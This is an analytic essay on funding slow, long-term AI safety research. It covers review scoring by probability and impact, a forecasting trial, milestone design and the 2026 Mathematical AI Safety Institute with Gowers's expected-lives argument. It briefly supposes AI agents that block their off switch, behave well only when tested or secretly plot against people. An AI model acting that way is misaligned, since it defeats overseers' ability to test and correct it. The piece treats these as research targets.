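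The evidence on expertise is stronger because the reviewers were assigned at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, a difference of 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues thought this was because experts noticed more of a proposal's faults. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals more than 30 places in the ranking on average. A funder can therefore considerably change which proposals win by changing how specialised its reviewers are. In the 2016 review of MIRI, by contrast, the adviser who had thought longest about AI safety was the most optimistic, but one case is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

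A 15-year project must also usually pass review several times. With three-year grants, it has to win five. The NSF was funding about one application in four when Boudreau and colleagues wrote. Suppose the first application has that chance and each renewal has an 80% chance, which is an invented and rather generous figure. The project then has only about a 10% chance of being funded for all 15 years. That is far too low for anyone planning a career around it, even though no panel has been unreasonable.

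### Scoring probability and impact separately

The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed a way to make reviewers fairer to risky research. *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* (Wu, 2023) explains that they identified three kinds of uncertainty in science: what the research will produce, how likely it is to succeed, and how much the result will be worth. They would ask reviewers to name the main expected outcome, give its probability, and rate its value on a scale such as 0 to 100. Multiplying the two numbers gives the project's expected value. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth 90 scores 9, so it ranks above a safer project with an 80% chance of a result worth 10, which scores 8.

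Wu describes three ways ordinary panels can prevent this. Reviewers decide for themselves how to combine the criteria, and may give feasibility too much weight. They also lower their scores after a colleague's criticism more readily than they raise them after praise. And one bad score can rule out a proposal when the cut-off is close to the top. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). If four reviewers give a proposal 1 and a fifth gives it 7, it averages 2.2 and ranks below one that everybody gave a 2.

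The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* reports a small trial of the idea in autumn 2023. The federation, an American policy organisation, worked with Metaculus and used five short proposals for new life-science research organisations. Nineteen reviewers finished, between three and six for each proposal. They assumed the project would get $50 million over five years, and each project had two milestones, one that its authors felt confident of reaching and one that was more ambitious. For each milestone, reviewers forecast:

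1. the probability that the team would reach it before 2031
2. how a panel in 2032 would rate its scientific impact
3. how that panel would rate its social impact

Impact ran from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice as much, so a score of s is worth 2^s. For milestones that build on each other, let u1 be the average of the scientific and social values of the first, u2 the value of reaching both, and P1 and P2 the probabilities of reaching each. The project's expected value is

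u1 × P1 + (u2 − u1) × P2

Suppose the first milestone scores 6 for science and 4 for society. These scores are worth 64 and 16, so u1 is their average, 40. The second milestone scores 8 and 6, worth 256 and 64, so u2 is 160, which is 120 more than u1. If the probabilities of reaching them are 60% and 30%, the expected value is 40 × 0.6 + 120 × 0.3, or 60. More than half of that comes from the second milestone, which the team will probably miss.

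The federation's published formula for independent milestones contains a mistake. It adds u1 × P1 to u2 × P2, which is the right answer, then subtracts (u1 + u2) times the probability of reaching both. A project certain to reach both milestones would therefore have an expected value of zero. Any funder that copies the method should leave out the subtraction.

The impact scale also prevents Pascal's mugging. Its highest score is worth 1,024, while the average NIH research grant scored about 5 for scientific impact, which is worth 32. A project can therefore count for at most 32 times as much as an average grant, and it needs at least a 1 in 32 chance of success to match a grant that is certain to have average impact. But preventing human extinction is presumably worth more than 32 average grants, so using the scale would also rule out some long shots that a sensible funder might accept. A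 funder could extend the top of the scale, but each added point would halve the required probability.

After setting aside complaints about the proposals themselves, the federation found that two-thirds of the reviewers thought well of the process or wanted to see it tried further. Some felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals gave too little detail about methods. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether the process would choose better projects than an ordinary panel. No one can check the forecasts until the deadlines pass.

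It did uncover a practical difficulty with milestones. In one proposal, a team promised to screen tens of thousands of genes and publish promising interactions. A reviewer pointed out that applicants benefit from vague wording because they can claim success with a "good enough" result. The reviewer wanted separate steps for building the gene library, checking that it worked, testing it against 20 types of virus and sharing it. The federation concluded that applicants shouldn't set their own milestones alone.

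### What a long proposal can offer

The same approach could make a slow AI safety project easier to judge. For the off-switch puzzle, almost any paper would meet a milestone such as "make progress on corrigibility". A better milestone would require a trained agent to complete a set task in 1,000 trials without blocking the off switch or pressing it, with some of the trials chosen by an independent team. Passing wouldn't prove the method safe for a much more capable system, because an agent might behave well only in tests. Failing would still be informative, and the funder would find out within a few years.

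Intermediate results are especially valuable if people can use them before the project ends. Suppose the 15-year programme also produces a partial method after five years that has a 0.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe, compared with 1% for the finished theory. The next table shows the total reduction in risk, in percentage points, under three of the forecasts above.

| Forecast | Finished theory only | With a usable result after five years |
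|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 0.004 | 0.036 |

A project's partial results supply nearly all of its value if AI arrives soon, but add little if AI is far away. An applicant who doesn't know when AI will arrive can therefore make the proposal much stronger by explaining what would be useful if it arrived in five, 15 or 25 years. A reviewer can then assess each answer without choosing a forecast.

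Stopping points save money on projects that aren't working. Suppose each 15-year project costs $1 million a year and nine out of ten are hopeless. A funder that pays for all 15 years spends $15 million on each. If a review after three years correctly stops the hopeless ones, the average cost falls to $4.2 million, and the same budget can start about three and a half times as many projects. Even if the review also stops half of the good ones by mistake, the funder gets about twice as many successes for its money as it would without a review. For this to work, the applicant has to say in advance what result would justify stopping. It also helps to give the team enough notice and money to wind down, so that its members can report bad news without suddenly losing their jobs.

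Finally, a project can train researchers who may be useful even if its theory is wrong. If only 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches to alignment, as MIRI's reader estimated, a programme that trained 10 more would increase their number by at least half. But people who learn how advanced AI works can also take jobs making it more powerful, so applicants who count training as a benefit should report what their earlier students went on to do.

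## The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, 2026

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a new organization in the San Francisco Bay Area, plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors into AI safety for a semester. MIRI's reader thought fewer people than that had ever tried an original approach to alignment. The institute's scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Just after winning a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, he announced that he was leaving mathematical research. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the institute's advisers, has defended the effort with a one-line expected-value argument.

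### Tsimerman's decision

Tsimerman received his medal in July 2026 for helping prove the André-Oort conjecture, a problem that connects geometry and number theory. At a press conference afterwards, he said he was going to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought a machine-learning laboratory was the best place for him to work on it.

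He left because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and was very worried that AI could kill everyone, according to Gowers's *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Neither worry was new. A Hebrew-language profile in Globes, *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), reports that he had already stopped supervising graduate students whose work didn't involve AI. For years he had waited to see whether the technology would become as useful as some researchers claimed, and then he watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself.

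In 2025 Tsimerman and Andrew Critch published a classification of ways in which AI might kill all or almost all of humanity. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), a Hungarian summary of an interview with Tsimerman, describes several. An AI indifferent to people might crowd out food production, AI agents might deliberately turn on humanity, or countries might use AI to fight wars of unprecedented destruction. Tsimerman wanted to make the danger concrete enough for people to work out countermeasures. But a list of routes to extinction doesn't show how likely any of them is, and Goertzel made the same complaint about the Singularity Institute in 2010.

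The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni jokingly compared OpenAI's latest recruitment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The comparison raises a reasonable doubt about whether talent for number theory carries over to AI safety. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit pointed out that a Fields medallist has no larger prize in mathematics left to win, and that AI agents have changed mathematics for anyone competitive.

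By early September Tsimerman's plans had changed, and he and Critch, who works at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). The mathematics writer Allyn Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman did this instead of taking the OpenAI job, though the institute will work with OpenAI and other AI companies. Critch had earlier estimated that MIRI's theoretical agenda would take 15 years to have an impact.

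### What the institute plans to do

Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI wants to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks and to encourage ways of addressing them. Tsimerman believes that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems without knowing the answers. In the abstract of the talk *AI Safety and Mathematics*, Tsimerman argued that even with good security and good policy, directing a superintelligent system to avoid catastrophe would be extremely complicated.

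Tsimerman wants to study the huge set of numbers that make up a trained neural network to find out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. He has also asked how AI systems can get along with one another and with people, and how to prove mathematically that a system isn't secretly plotting. These questions concern the kind of system that companies now build, so Open Philanthropy's main doubt about MIRI's agenda, that it might not apply to deep learning, is less of a concern here. Karnofsky's comparison with cryptography still applies, because the value of a proof that a system isn't plotting depends on how well it defines plotting.

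Tsimerman has a low opinion of current practice. In Qubit's account, he says developers ask a model to be nice, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays nice for long enough. He would prefer strictly controlled tests in which a model can't take certain actions until some other condition holds, though he admits this is much harder to do than to describe. He also wants government and international bodies to examine every model before its release.

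The first research semester begins in January 2027. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will hold seminars, run working groups and teach newcomers existing theories. It will skip peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs. Tsimerman says MAISI "would be thrilled to be scooped" by someone who solved the problem before it opened. Publishing this way makes sense if time is short, but it deprives funders of an outside check. MAISI has the academic credentials that Muehlhauser thought MIRI lacked, though a Fields Medal isn't evidence of success in AI safety.

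Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reports an annual budget, how long the $10 million should last, any milestones, or a full list of advisers. They also don't report how much the institute expects to reduce the risk.

### Eight million expected lives

Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, this would surely be worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the sum is

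8.3 billion × 0.001 = 8.3 million lives

This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the answer is 830,000.

The calculation counts only people alive now, so someone who gives no weight to future generations can accept it. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is also much higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. But Gowers introduces the reduction in risk with "if", and multiplying it by the population can't show that mathematicians would achieve it. That reduction is the marginal probability, which Thornley identified as the one that matters in deciding whether a bet is Pascalian.

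Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points for $10 million, or $1.25 per life, would be a remarkable achievement. It would be 10,000 times as cost-effective as Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. But Gowers was writing about what mathematicians might do, not what the first grant would buy, and a larger effort would cost more.

A donor can still ask how far the effect could fall before malaria bed nets became the better choice. The next calculation uses Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life for bed nets, rounds the population to 8 billion, and assumes that $10 million is the project's entire cost:

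- $10 million ÷ $4,000 = 2,500 lives saved by bed nets
- 2,500 ÷ 8 billion = a reduction in risk of about 1 in 3.2 million
- Gowers's 1 in 1,000 could therefore fall by a factor of 3,200

If the project cost $100 million, also an assumed figure, it would have to lower the risk by 1 in 320,000 to match bed nets, which is 320 times smaller than Gowers's figure of 0.1 percentage points. By the same standard, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would justify spending up to $32 billion.

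How hard these targets are to reach depends on the baseline risk. The next table shows what share of that risk the project would have to remove. The first two rows use the median forecasts for 2100 from the 2022 tournament, and the last two use higher figures that people in AI safety often give.

| Baseline risk of extinction from AI | Share to remove for Gowers's 0.1 points | Share to remove to match bed nets, at $10 million |
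|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 in 4 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 3% (domain experts) | 1 in 30 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 960,000 |

If the superforecasters' figure is right, mathematicians would have to remove about a quarter of the extinction risk from AI this century to achieve Gowers's reduction, which seems far too much to expect. A much smaller reduction would be enough for a donation to MAISI to do as much good as one to bed nets, so a donor could think Gowers wildly optimistic and still give to MAISI.

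The wide margin over the break-even point is less reassuring because nobody has measured how much the project would lower the risk. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $10 million would lower it by 1 in 10 million and save 800 expected lives, about a third as many as the same money would save if spent on bed nets. The project could also do harm, since a better understanding of how neural networks learn might help companies build more powerful ones. A 1 in 3.2 million chance of causing extinction would cancel the entire break-even benefit.

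### Gowers's own uncertainty

Gowers had reasons beyond the eight million lives for joining MAISI's scientific advisory panel. He says that he is no expert and wasn't as worried as Tsimerman. He joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with such high stakes he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He also agreed with Tsimerman that mathematicians have suitable training. This is a good reason to spend some time on the subject, even without any particular estimate of the risk, but a funder with $10 million to spend needs a stronger one.

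Until recently Gowers had worried more about climate change. He admits that he avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had similarly once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

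In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people, and that it wasn't clear an AI would have any. He now calls his old objections "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies, which have replies of their own. He thinks anyone who dismisses the danger should at least know the replies and be able to answer them.

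He has since read Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, within 24 hours, and found it better than he had expected. But he says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone. He also reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical foundations, especially in the short term. Tsimerman responds that the world needs "all hands on deck". That is a reason for mathematicians to help if they would otherwise do nothing about AI, but a weaker one for a donor, who could give the same $10 million to people working on a treaty.

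### Evidence for the probability

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* made a broader objection in September 2026, a month before Gowers's post. It argues that people will accept nearly any sacrifice when they weigh it against the end of humanity. But we can learn little about how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be, so its likelihood needs separate evidence.

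The point about cost applies more to Bostrom's argument than to Gowers's. At $4,000 a life, lowering the risk to the 8 billion people now alive by one in a million is worth $32 million, but lowering it by one in a billion is worth only $32,000. So when only present lives count, a project with a small enough probability of success is not worth funding. The objection is still right about evidence, and anyone free to choose the probability can still justify almost any cost.

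The article's example of how to proceed comes from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the nuclear reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that the reactions could not. The first bomb test went ahead three years later.

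Bethe and Konopinski could do this because they had a theory of the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI, and MAISI hopes to supply part of one. In a later essay, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics critical to rigorously understanding a technology's theoretical foundation. If the institute's research can provide better evidence, the demand for that evidence is also an argument for funding it. The research can't assess all of the risk, because some of it depends on what companies and governments choose to do, which a theorem about neural networks can't predict. The demand for extraordinary evidence also makes more sense for a very costly measure, such as halting AI development, than for $10 million of research into whether the danger is real.

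Other critics doubted that anyone could estimate the probability. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk to late-night dorm-room talk. It also endorsed a complaint by Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. The same complaint applies to mathematicians, who aren't usually experts on engineered diseases or food supplies.

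The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes one attempt to improve forecasts of AI disasters. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has long asked forecasters to predict something measurable by a fixed date and then checked who was right. This method is little use for testing a prediction that everyone will die, so Tetlock is involved in a project in which AI systems forecast a range of AI disasters, starting with the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. So far these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record on smaller disasters wouldn't prove that the forecasts of larger ones were right, but it would give donors more evidence than they have now.

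### How mathematicians and funders have responded

Many mathematicians have become alarmed about AI, but most of their documented statements concern the danger itself, not whether mathematical research can reduce it. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026) argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians could see the speed of progress independently of the AI companies. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. The number of signatories later rose to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*.

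The letter says that AI models now match the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. It infers that the models are probably as strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity and the development of biological weapons, and calls the situation an emergency. Mathematicians are well placed to judge the first claim, but the second extrapolates to fields in which they have no special expertise. Neither claim includes a probability of extinction.

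In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the future of their profession. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies "to advance discovery, human understanding, and AI safety". None of the summit's five working groups was specifically about safety, and most of the recommendations concern training, publication and careers.

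The clearest response from a funder is Coefficient Giving's $10 million commitment to MAISI, which is more than the $6.9 million total of its three grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2019. It committed the money before MAISI held its first semester, whereas it gave MIRI a much smaller first grant after months of reviewing finished papers. In November, Jackson reported that the institute was still looking for other donors.
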